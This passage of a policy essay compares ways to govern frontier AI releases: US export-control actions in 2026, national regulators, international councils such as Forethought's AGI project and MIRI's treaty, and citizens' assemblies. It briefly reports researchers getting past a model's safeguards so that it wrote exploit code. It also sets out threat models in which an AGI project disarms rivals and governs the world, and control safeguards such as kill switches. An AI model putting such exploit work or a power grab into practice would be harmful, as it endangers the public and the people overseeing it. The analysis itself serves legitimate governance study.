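The Trump administration had opposed AI regulation, but in June 2026 it intervened in the release of frontier models three times, without any new law. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 at the start of the month. According to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), the order told a group led by the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying and code-breaking agency, to design a framework for reviewing new models. Developers would give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its release, and the NSA's director would decide which models the framework covered.

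Participation is voluntary because an executive order cannot create a licensing system without authority from Congress. But in late July, Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that people still doubted whether it was voluntary in practice. The government's treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI explains the doubt.

Anthropic launched the models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Within days, researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic, as reported by TechCentral, they had simply asked the model to read some software and fix its flaws. Fable 5 found weaknesses and in one case wrote code that could exploit them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to Bessent, and about a day later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placed both models under export controls, which normally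 restrict the sale of sensitive goods abroad.

Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) dated the order to 12 June and said it required Anthropic to suspend access for foreign users. War on the Rocks noted that the restriction also covered Anthropic's employees. Anthropic switched off both models worldwide.

Accounts differ on how long the suspension lasted. De Mooy counted nineteen days, Axios reported two and a half weeks of negotiation, and TechCentral said access returned after two weeks. Part of the difference may come from counting the negotiations rather than the whole shutdown.

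The decision was formally Lutnick's. He published no criteria for it, and Anthropic complained that his letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. It is not publicly known whether anyone independent checked Amazon's findings before he acted. Anthropic disputed how serious the findings were and showed that weaker models from its rivals could do the same. There was no published protocol for judging Anthropic's claim or for deciding what it had to fix to get its models back.

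OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was due next, and according to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the administration asked OpenAI to withhold it temporarily. Hoping to avoid what had happened to Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to a staged release, offering the model at first only to partners that the government had vetted. About two weeks later, after negotiations and tests with the Commerce Department, OpenAI released the model to the public. De Mooy put the number of approved organisations at roughly 100 and found no published criteria for choosing them.

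These episodes complicate the claim that governments are too slow to control a release. Lutnick acted within about a day, as fast as any company board could, but he skipped the steps that make a regulator slow, such as a hearing, an independent test and written reasons.

### The 30-day limit

Hassabis's plan and Executive Order 14409 both allow up to 30 days for review. Some evaluations take longer, so the rules need to cover what happens when time runs out. The GPT-5.6 case left this unclear, along with when the review period starts and who may extend it.

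De Mooy would set a maximum period for review and let the developer release the model when it ends. Officials who wanted more time would have to name a legal power that allowed it and explain why they were using it. This stops a reviewer from blocking a model by doing nothing, but it also means a model could be released before its tests are finished. Her rule is easier to accept for a model that stays on the developer's servers, because a regulator could still order its withdrawal. The case for waiting until the tests are complete is stronger if the developer plans to publish the weights.

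Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, questioned whether release is the right time to test a model. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), she warned that checks just before a launch would be under time pressure and could easily be rushed. A model can also do damage before release, if employees misuse it or an adversary steals it. She suggested that outsiders regularly assess the most capable models inside each company, perhaps every quarter. These assessments would cover internal deployment, which a test tied to the US market would miss, and no product launch would depend on when they finished.

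Even with plenty of time for testing, the results would be uncertain. Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy argued in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations that the science of testing frontier models is not settled. Models quickly reach the top score on existing benchmarks, testers often fail to report how uncertain their results are, and a certificate may no longer hold if the system changes the next day. Weak tests are a problem for any council, but a regulator whose "pass" has legal force would give them more weight than they deserve.

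### Industry capture

A regulator is "captured" when it starts serving the industry it is meant to control. An industry-funded standards body is open to this suspicion. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compared it with the credit-rating agencies of the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the issuers of the securities they rated. FINRA requires its public governors to outnumber its industry representatives, but even public governors can develop conflicts of interest over time and shift the board's attention towards the industry's priorities.

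They proposed dividing the work by who pays for it. Only neutral funds would pay for writing the standards that define a safe model, while AI companies could pay for shared testing tools that every evaluator would use. This answers the strongest version of the complaint, since no company would finance the rules that apply to it. But someone else would have to supply the neutral money, and the Standards Authority's founders have not announced where theirs will come from.

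Competitors worry more about being shut out than about lenient tests. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reported that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law, was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions from that law while lobbying for new rules. He warned that this could look like "moat digging", an attempt to keep rivals out.

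Hassabis partly answers this objection by basing his threshold on capability. A start-up with a weaker model would face no test, and any organisation could become a frontier developer by building a strong enough model. But the body would choose the benchmarks, and a board with industry members could set the threshold where it would hurt a competitor. Amodei's threshold, the amount of computing power used in training, is harder to manipulate in this way because a developer can calculate it in advance. The Great American AI Act would set it at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the figure in the EU's AI Act. De Mooy pointed out that developers can stay just under such a number, or make a model much more capable through further training that uses little computing power. She would use the computing threshold only as a first screen, followed by tests of the model's capabilities.

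A government agency would not need the companies' money, but it would recruit from the same small group of experts. Christiano, for example, was a founding trustee of Anthropic's Trust, and by September 2026 he was on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and advising CAISI. Two contributors to the Carnegie report on California's law have since gone to work for companies that the law covers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar for Anthropic and Dean Ball for OpenAI. These cases suggest that public funding would reduce the risk of capture without removing it, and that an agency would need rules for staff who move between it and the companies. They don't show that anyone acted improperly.

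### Secrecy

The White House has said it will keep the framework under Executive Order 14409 secret. Days after Trump signed the order, according to De Mooy, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. A developer may therefore not know whether its next model needs review, and the public may not learn that a review took place.

An AI regulator would have good reasons to keep some of its work secret. Nguyen, the NSA's former chief AI officer, and his co-authors observed that no FINRA examination has ever produced information that was itself a national security asset. An AI regulator would soon produce such information, for instance by discovering exactly how a model could break into a power grid. It would also be a prime target for spies because it would have early access to every leading company's models. Handling its findings too openly could help attackers,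 but too much secrecy could turn the regulator into a branch of the intelligence services without their usual safeguards.

De Mooy's reply is that the government can keep its test methods secret while publishing the rules. Export controls have worked this way for decades. The government published the strength of encryption or the speed of a computer that brought a product under control, so companies could work out their obligations, and it kept its own technical assessments classified. For AI, she would have it publish:

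- the kinds of capability that trigger a review;
- the possible outcomes, such as approval, approval with conditions or a limited delay;
- yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long it took and what it decided;
- prompt notice of any restriction, with the reason.

The developer would also get a written explanation and could appeal to another authority. These proposals would not reveal any test questions. Hassabis's body would also need to keep its questions secret, but it could publish its protocol. By this standard, the administration's framework is far more secret than its purpose requires. The Standards Authority could be more open, though a private organisation without a government supervisor would have no legal duty to publish anything.

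### Political discretion

Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that Amodei had called for a government power to block dangerous models two days before Lutnick's order. The government then used a much older power to restrict the models of his company, Anthropic. Relations were already bad, as the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March after the company sought limits on how the military could use its models. There is no public proof that this dispute influenced the June order, but without published criteria, officials could not easily show that it hadn't.

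The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, warned that export controls had become "a standing policy tool" that an administration could use against any company it found inconvenient. Such critics see the episode as a reason to distrust Amodei's agency. An official who can block a model for safety reasons can also threaten to block it for political ones, and a developer with billions of dollars at stake may give in before the case reaches a judge.

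The episode also supports Amodei's side, because Lutnick acted without a statute designed for AI. A law that named four risks, required an outside assessment and guarded against favouritism would have made the order harder to issue on the evidence of one company's researchers. Hassabis's body might also have helped, because its testers would have examined Fable 5 before launch and the company could have worked with them to repair a flaw discovered later.

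But neither plan would remove the export-control powers that Lutnick used. Unless Congress also limited those powers, an administration could use them to overrule a standards body or an agency. Whichever regulator the United States creates, the law would have to say that the government can stop a frontier model only through that regulator, with a narrow exception for emergencies.

Users abroad would still depend on American decisions. When Anthropic switched off its models, its customers in other countries lost access too, and their governments had no part in the order. TechCentral noted that African governments, including South Africa's, would have no say in Hassabis's body, although its verdicts could determine which models their citizens can use. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy expected allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an American, industry-funded body as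 the judge of international standards.

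## The case for a council of states

A council of states would give a vote to some of the governments that had no say in the American export order of June 2026. A system able to shift the balance of power between member countries could go into use only if several of them agreed.

A model that can break into well-protected networks is useful to armies and spies as well as criminals. The country that controls its release decides which governments get it early, to repair their own networks or attack someone else's. A national regulator could judge the model's safety perfectly and still overlook the effect on other countries, because it answers only to its own. If the developer publishes the weights, no other country can undo the decision.

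Amodei had asked for an American agency in June, and in September he went further. When an interviewer asked him in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* whether he would give up the technology to the government, he answered, "To the right combination of governments." He feared that a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company could. He then softened the offer, saying he was thinking of oversight or "joint governance" by democratically elected governments and was unsure about handing anything over.

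In a longer transcript published by Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, Amodei added that this "would be the work of years". Obsolete objected that he also expects AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as soon as next year, so the technology could arrive long before the governments are ready. Amodei did not describe the joint body's members or voting rules, or say whether it could stop a release.

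William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar set out a fuller argument in *AGI and World Government* (2026), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society should prepare for very advanced AI. Their four-step argument concerns *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which Forethought defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can.

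1. Whoever builds AGI first has to decide whose instructions it ultimately follows. The obvious choice is the project's own governing board.
2. If AGI speeds up AI research enough, it soon leads to *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than any human.
3. The project could then automate the economy, disarm other powers and stop anyone else from catching up.
4. The board would in effect govern the world, unless it chose to give the power back.

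MacAskill and Hadshar would rather have several governments on that board than one, because if one turned authoritarian the others could oppose it. They like a company even less, because corporate governance was not designed to control political power. They hold these conclusions weakly, and much depends on the second step. If progress is slower, or rivals soon catch up, the case for a council of states rests on the more ordinary dangers of cyberattack and military advantage.

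### Forethought's project: a council with an American majority

MacAskill designed such a council in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He based it on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Governments would jointly pay for a project to develop AGI and hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the work. Members would need the project's approval to train any model outside the project with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. The council would therefore control development as well as release.

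The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share sensitive intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the manufacture of advanced chips. Other countries could buy shares and join later. Every country with more than 1% of the investment would have a seat on the board of governors, and countries would vote in proportion to their shares. Companies could also buy shares but would get no seats or votes.

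| Shareholders | Share of the project |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing, half of it split equally and half by population | 10% |
| Later members, including companies, which buy in stages | 23% |

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, which means six of the nine. They include

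- when to deploy a model or publish its weights;
- what limits to put on its written values, for instance to prevent loyalty to one country or person;
- which company builds AGI;
- which countries to exclude from membership or from good standing;
- how to amend and enforce the treaty.

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the core of its plan as a division of control in which the partners get real influence over a few important questions and the United States runs the project from day to day. The plan doesn't specify whether internal deployment counts as deployment. If internal deployment doesn't count, the United States could use a new model inside the project, including for AI research, without any partner's consent.

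The rule that six of the nine founders must agree protects the United States' partners more than the two-thirds vote does. The United States can veto anything, because the other members together hold only 48% of the vote. To reach two thirds, it needs about 15 more percentage points, which it could get from later members even if all eight other founders objected. Under the six-founder rule, any four founders can block a decision. But the draft treaty attached to MacAskill's proposal omits that rule and requires only two thirds of the vote share.

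The non-voting shares make the omission more serious. If companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%. It could then approve a release by itself if the treaty counted only voting shares. The same might be true before anyone had bought the non-voting shares. A final treaty would need to restore the founders' rule or require two thirds of all shares, sold or unsold.

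The plan also has physical safeguards in case the United States tries to seize the project. Half the computing power would be on American territory and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allows it, each founding country would hold part of the encrypted weights, and two thirds of them would have to agree to unlock the weights. MacAskill concedes that the United States might not accept the kill switches.

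He thinks it might accept the rest because it would keep control of most decisions, share the cost, attract foreign researchers and get the first claim on scarce chips. Partners could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or build a rival project. He admits such threats are unlikely today and expects them to become credible only if governments believe AGI is close.

MacAskill published the design as work in progress that he does not plan to continue, and described it as "almost certainly off-base in the specifics". He worries that such an unusual body would be bureaucratic, make bad decisions and concentrate too much power, and that well-regulated private companies might do better. He has also become more hesitant about the design since he wrote it. He now thinks it more likely that AI will speed up its own development only modestly, and that commercial incentives will lead companies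 to make their systems do what people intend.

### MIRI's treaty: a council that oversees a ban

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, wants a council of states as part of a treaty that would forbid superintelligence and much of the training and research that leads towards it, possibly for decades. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted the treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Developers would not bring finished frontier models to this council for release, because the treaty would stop them from training such models.

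The treaty bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations. That is a thousandth of Forethought's limit and less than the roughly 3×10²⁴ that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs below 10²² operations need no permission. Runs in between need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side can refuse. This approval, required before training starts, is the closest the treaty comes to a gate.

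An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, governs the agreement. It sets policy and the budget and approves inspections of suspected sites. It can act only by consensus, and if the two disagree, the existing rules stay in force. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the same arrangement.

A Coalition Technical Body under the Council tracks AI chips, checks what data centres use them for, tests models and enforces the limits on research. The Council appoints the body's Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once, and can recall him or her early. The Technical Body can change technical rules, but any Council member can veto its decisions.

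Suppose researchers find a way to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computation, and the Director-General proposes lowering the ceiling from 10²⁴ operations to 10²³. If either the United States or China vetoes the proposal, the ceiling stays where it is. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can lower the ceiling immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both countries approve it. The veto also applies to raising the ceiling, so the United States could block an increase that China wanted.

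Scher and colleagues value this because it protects the ban from short-term pressure to relax it. But the ban can weaken even if the ceiling stays the same. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. After two years at that rate, a training run at the ceiling would produce a model that would have needed nine times as much computation at the start. The treaty restricts research to prevent this. If those restrictions fail, a deadlock over lowering the ceiling benefits whoever wants to continue development.

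The vetoes also weaken enforcement against the two strongest members. The Council must agree by consensus to inspect a suspected site and, apparently, to find that a country has broken the treaty. The draft does not suspend an accused country's veto, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory.

The treaty compensates in two ways. China and the United States each run their own intelligence effort and receive everything the Technical Body learns. Any signatory may also take "protective actions" against a state that is trying to build superintelligence, from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, these actions must be a last resort, and the Council reviews them afterwards. The final sanction against China or the United States is therefore the threat of attack, which either country can carry out without the other's vote.

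### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when no other country had the atomic bomb, the United States offered to put atomic energy under international control. Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Truman, presented the plan to a new United Nations commission. An international authority would own or manage every activity that could contribute to a bomb, from uranium mining onwards, and would license and inspect harmless uses. Baruch took most of this from a report by a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. He added punishment for countries that broke the rules and insisted that no country could use a veto to escape it.

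Baruch wanted to remove the veto of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council only in cases where a state broke the ban on atomic weapons. He argued that the ban would have little value if a great power could break it and then veto the punishment. Acheson thought the clause would achieve nothing, since only a war could punish a great power, and that it would almost certainly lose Soviet support for the plan.

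The Soviet Union refused. The United States and its friends had a majority in the UN, so without a veto Moscow expected to lose any vote that mattered. Foreign inspectors would have entered a closed country, and an authority outside Moscow's control would have run part of its industry. The sequence also favoured the Americans, who would have kept their bombs until the control system was working.

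Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would first ban the bomb and destroy existing weapons within three months. The veto would remain. The commission endorsed the American approach at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Without Soviet consent the vote had no effect, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

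A country has good reason to stay out of a council if it expects to be outvoted on its own security. MIRI's draft addresses this by giving China a veto like the one the Soviet Union wanted to keep, but this raises Baruch's problem of how to punish a violator that can veto the punishment. Forethought's project would put China in the kind of permanent minority that the Soviet Union feared. MacAskill accepts this because he expects the United States to reject China as a founder anyway.

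The 1946 talks might have failed even without the veto clause. Stalin was already building a bomb, and the United States tested two more of its own in July while the talks went on.

Some differences between AI and atomic energy would make a halt easier, and others would make it harder. In 1946 only the United States had the technology, and the Soviet Union had to trust it to disarm. The United States and China both have frontier developers today, and Scher and colleagues put the American lead at about six months, so a simultaneous halt would be less one-sided. But private companies now earn large revenues from AI, which makes stopping more expensive. Thieves can also copy a model's weights, which they can't do with enriched uranium. Advanced chips are more like uranium because few factories can make them, so MIRI's treaty relies heavily on finding and counting them.

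### Countries without a vote

Both designs exclude most of the world from the important decisions. MacAskill calls his list of founders "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" and defends it as perhaps the only version the United States would accept. Countries outside the project that stop training frontier models would get shares, cheap access to AI, trade in AI products and a promise that nobody will use AI to violate their sovereignty. They would depend on the members to keep that promise, and the members would also vote on who is in good standing.

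MacAskill and Hadshar also argue that moving from one ruler to a coalition representing a hundred million people makes the number of people represented a hundred million times larger. Moving from a coalition representing several hundred million to one representing all eight billion makes it only about ten times larger. This is a reason to fear a dictator more than a small coalition, but a citizen of an excluded country would still have no means of objecting to a release.

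Giving every country one vote would create a different unfairness. A voter in any of around a hundred small countries would have at least a hundred times as much power as an American voter. Allocating votes by population would reward any country that used advanced AI to multiply its citizens quickly, perhaps by counting digital ones. MacAskill and Hadshar therefore want fixed, weighted votes, though they admit the weights could become badly out of date. A global citizens' assembly would bring in people directly and so avoid having to weight countries.

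Under MIRI's treaty, countries outside the Executive Council can raise complaints, suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years. The Council can invite some of them into its debates, but none of them can vote, even on amendments to the treaty they signed. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council can change the rules quickly, and they expect other powerful states to negotiate their way onto it.

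Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, is a special case in both plans. MacAskill leaves it off the list of founders to make it easier for China to join later. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound by their treaty without signing, as it does with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Authoritarian members

A council that includes China gives an authoritarian government power over AI in democracies. MacAskill and Hadshar want to avoid this. They cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join a multilateral project. They conclude that a worldwide council might make authoritarian rule more likely.

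Scher and colleagues reply that a ban without China would fail, because China could build the banned systems. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares their treaty with defensive alliances that former enemies formed against an urgent common threat. Scher and colleagues also argue that the present course is the greater danger to freedom, since one to ten people at a private company could end up controlling superintelligence.

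The case for giving an authoritarian state a seat depends largely on what the council does. Members of Forethought's council would share control of the most powerful AI system in the world and decide whom it obeys, so an authoritarian member could help to shape it. Under MIRI's treaty, China could refuse to relax a limit or block a training run, but it could not use the Council to build anything. China's membership is therefore easier to justify under the treaty. The remaining danger is surveillance, because the treaty has governments interview AI researchers and keep track of where they work. Scher and colleagues want narrow legal powers and transparency to prevent abuse, but these safeguards would be harder to secure in China than in a democracy.

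### Deadlock

MacAskill prefers his project to one led by the UN partly because a UN project could stall in the Security Council. His own council could stall only on major decisions. If the members cannot agree on a release, the model presumably stays unreleased. This is safer if the model is dangerous, but it could delay a model that other countries urgently need to repair their software. A few founders could also hold up a release to win concessions on something else.

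MIRI's treaty keeps the ban in place when its two members disagree, but a government that opposes an emergency tightening can wait for the thirty days to run out.

### Racing outside the agreement

A country that stays outside can keep building while the members hold back. Scher and colleagues estimate that even if the United States and China both halted, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years unless the two enforced the halt worldwide. MIRI argues that universal membership is unnecessary if the coalition controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. It could then deny an outsider computing power and detect a large project early. The argument is strongest while frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, and it weakens as better methods reduce that number.

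Members might also leave. MIRI's treaty requires twelve months' notice and makes a departing country give up its large chip clusters, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its nuclear programme despite sanctions.

Forethought's project would try to win the race to AGI outright. It would fund training runs three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, and countries that refused to cooperate would lose access to AI-related trade. This would bring AGI sooner, which MacAskill accepts because a project with a secure lead could slow down at the dangerous moments without being overtaken. The partners would have some influence over whether it slowed down, through a safety policy that needs a two-thirds vote. Otherwise the United States could set the pace alone and might not want to slow down.

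Amodei sees the same temptation. He points to nuclear arms agreements with the Soviet Union as a possible model for a joint limit on the speed of AI progress, but he told CBS News that the military advantage of pulling ahead makes such a limit very difficult. He did not know whether it was possible but thought governments should try.

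## The case for seats for the public and affected groups

A company board, a regulator or a council of states would leave the decision to executives, specialists or officials. Other writers want seats for the people who would live with the consequences. This is close to the *all-affected principle*, the view that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it.

Suppose testers find that a new model could help chemists discover drugs, but estimate a one-in-a-thousand chance that it helps someone start a deadly epidemic within a year. The testers can explain how they reached that figure and how far to trust it, but their training doesn't equip them to judge whether the drugs are worth the risk. In a speech summarised in DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, Claudia Chwalisz said that experts can tell people what is possible, but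 that working out what is desirable takes public deliberation.

In practice the two questions overlap. A tester who checks whether the system can help with biological weapons but ignores job losses has already chosen which harms matter. That is a reason to involve the public in deciding what to test for, and not only in the final vote.

Elected officials have a stronger claim than experts to decide which risks are worth taking, because voters can remove them. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, doubts that this is enough. He argues in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026) that Americans think so little of Congress that many would reject whatever it decided about a model's values. Officials may also ignore what voters want. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* cites polling in which 67% of Americans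 think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. Four in five want the government to keep safety rules even if they slow development, yet President Trump opposes binding regulation and can veto it.

But polls can't replace a council. Frazier (2026) points out in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* that they give only broad indications of how people would judge a proposal. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might still want a particular model released so that hospitals can use it to repair their software. To find out, somebody would have to give that person the evidence and time to think about it.

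### Drawing members by lot

A citizens' assembly is a group of residents chosen by lottery to make recommendations. Organisers usually invite a large random sample of residents and draw the members from those who accept, so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, education and region. Members hear from and question specialists who disagree with one another. They then talk in small groups, where a facilitator keeps a few confident speakers from dominating. Finally, they draft recommendations and vote on them.

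France held an assembly on whether to change its end-of-life law. According to Chwalisz (2024), 184 people spent 27 days on it between December 2022 and April 2023 and questioned more than 60 experts. They sent President Macron a report with 67 recommendations, and Chwalisz put agreement on these at 92%. They wanted the law to allow euthanasia and assisted dying under certain conditions, and they wanted more money for palliative care.

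That question resembles a release decision in one way, since doctors can describe an illness but have no special authority on when the law should let a patient die. However, the assembly was advising on one law that might last for decades, while a release council would have to consider a new model every few months.

Lotteries also spread the work. DemocracyNext's *AI Governance* points out that AI affects everybody but nobody can take part in every decision, so drawing lots lets people take turns.

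### Seats for organised groups

A constituency council gives fixed seats to organised groups instead. A council of twelve might have three seats each for workers, users, civil society and poorer countries. The delegates would arrive with an idea of what their groups need and could bargain over conditions. For example, a delegate from a poorer country might accept a staged release of a model that finds software flaws, but only if that country's banks and hospitals got early access along with American ones. A union delegate might ask for notice before employers could use the model to replace staff.

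These groups also outlast any single decision. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that researchers concentrate too much on temporary groups drawn by lot and should study enduring publics, which shape how people act together over time. The article is about research rather than council seats, but the distinction also matters for a council. A citizens' assembly disbands after its vote, while a union will still exist when the next model is ready and can campaign or go to court if the developer ignores a condition.

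Reserving seats for organised groups leaves people without an organisation unheard. A freelance translator who belongs to no union may lose more from a release than anyone with a delegate on the council. A lottery could select that translator, so a council might reasonably reserve some seats for groups and fill others by lot.

### Landemore and Tang's stag hunt

The most ambitious recent proposal for an assembly comes from Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister and now its cyber ambassador. They wrote *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) eleven days after Amodei called for a slower pace and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him. They wanted to explain why the race continued anyway.

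They see a race between companies inside a race between the governments in Washington and Beijing. American companies and officials argue against binding rules by saying that China would win if the United States slowed down. If the race between governments ended, the companies would lose that excuse.

People often treat such a race as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does best by racing whatever the other side does. Landemore and Tang think both races are closer to a *stag hunt*, named after a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A party of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. Every hunter would rather have the stag, but one who stops trusting the others will take the hare. The stag represents a slowdown long enough to make frontier AI safe, and the hare represents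 the lead that one company or country gets by racing on alone.

Some invented numbers show how this works. The table gives the reward to one country for each combination of choices.

| | Its rival slows down | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The country slows down | 4 | 0 |
| The country races | 2 | 2 |

If the country thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to slow down, it should slow down too, because a 50% chance of a payoff of 4 has an expected value of 2. With more players, each one has to be trusted more. If six rivals must all slow down and each independently has a 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all six do is 0.9⁶, or about 53%, just above the 50% threshold.

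Landemore and Tang conclude that the players need assurance more than they need a world power to force them. Assurance requires a way to check what everyone is doing and a witness all sides believe. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could do some of the checking. But the companies engage these evaluators and set the risk thresholds they apply, so a rival company has little reason to trust their verdict, and a rival government has even less. Landemore and Tang therefore want a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

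Such an assembly could hear the evaluators and report publicly whether each developer was keeping to an agreed pace. It could also help decide what that pace should be. Neither task requires legal power. If the assembly reported that an American company had broken the limit, Chinese developers would know they no longer had to hold back, and that prospect might deter the company from breaking it. The assembly's members could not examine a model themselves, so they would need their own evaluators with the same access. Otherwise, they would be vouching for tests that the companies had arranged.

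Much depends on whether the race is a stag hunt. If racing while the rival slows down were worth 5 instead of 2, the table would describe a prisoner's dilemma. Each country would then race even if it were certain the other was holding back, so even a perfect witness would change nothing. The military advantage that worries Amodei could make racing worth that much.

The governments' reactions to his essay were not encouraging. According to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), Trump dismissed the warnings as exaggerated. His science adviser, David Sacks, told companies they were free to slow down on their own. China's foreign ministry complained of fearmongering and "vicious competition". A government that thinks the danger is exaggerated sees little value in a joint slowdown, so it might prefer the hare even if it trusted everyone else. An assembly could perhaps persuade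 such a government that the danger is real, but Landemore and Tang's argument is about trust.

### A faster consultation online

*Why picking citizens at random could be the best way* (2023), by Landemore, Andrew Sorota and Tang, gave an early version of the case for drawing lots. The three also called for in-person deliberation in as many countries as possible, leading to a global assembly. By 2026, Landemore feared there was too little time for this. In August she published a quicker plan, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, which proposed starting online and adding slower stages if time allowed.

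1. AI chatbots would ask people around the world what they want AI to do for them, what it should never do and who should govern it. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each have roughly a billion monthly users. Models would combine the answers into a draft "global constitution" for AI within months, and could show where regions disagree.
2. People would then discuss the draft with one another online in real time, with AI systems as facilitators. They could correct or replace what the models had written.
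3. Local and national assemblies would follow, ideally with referendums. A global assembly, convened by the United Nations, could ratify, amend or replace the earlier text.

The first stage depends on the companies whose products the constitution is meant to govern, and on their models to summarise people's views fairly. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 frontier models with surveys of people in 88 countries. The models' responses often reflected more extreme values than those of the average respondent, and some models were more secular or individualist than any society surveyed. She suggests having several models debate the draft. This would at least leave a record of their disagreements, but a handful of companies would still control all the models.

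Landemore accepts that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, because the people who use chatbots may not represent everyone else. She answers that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations kept the texts and corrected the exclusion. That comparison doesn't help her much, because those corrections took generations, and her reason for proposing the quick version is that there may be very little time.

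The constitution would have about as much force as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners cite but no court can enforce. Landemore expects countries or companies that refuse to take part to lose access to joint safety research, favourable deals on chips and diplomatic credibility. Only the governments and companies that control the research and the chips could impose those losses, so the constitution's force would depend on their willingness to act on it. It wouldn't approve or block any model, although a release council could use it as a standard.

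### The People's AI Constitution Council

Frazier's plan has a more definite source of pressure, US government spending. He proposes a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 Americans, chosen by lot to represent the country, who would serve for two years. They would first spend three months learning how AI works and how developers use written constitutions to shape their models. Experts in government and industry would prepare the course, and the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, would probably help vet it.

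The members would then choose three constitutions from a pool. Frontier developers, universities and nonprofit research groups could submit candidates, and so could members of the public who collected 100,000 signatures. CAISI would analyse the candidates and study how models trained on each one behaved. The three texts would stay in force for two years unless CAISI reconvened the Council because new capabilities had made one of them inadequate.

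A developer that wanted federal contracts would have to offer a model trained on one of the three. It could still train its other models differently, or turn the contracts down. Frazier expects few companies to turn down such lucrative business, and thinks private customers would come to prefer models that met the same standard.

The three-way choice weakens this pressure because developers can submit their own constitutions, and a company whose text made the list would not have to change anything. The Council also has no say over releases, so a developer could sell a dangerous model to everyone except the federal government. To give the Council that power, Congress would have to make the Council's approval a condition of deployment, which is a much larger step than changing what the government buys.

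### What public input has changed so far

Developers have already asked the public for advice several times. The figures below come from Landemore, who advised OpenAI on its programme.

| Exercise | Who took part | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Discussed harassment in virtual reality in small online groups |
| Anthropic, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Supplied principles for a model's constitution |
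| OpenAI, 2023 | 10 teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants | Built trial methods for collecting public input |
| Meta, 2023 and 2024 | More than 1,000 people each time, from several countries | Discussed chatbots' openness with users, cultural sensitivity and data retention |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries | Told an AI interviewer how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for |

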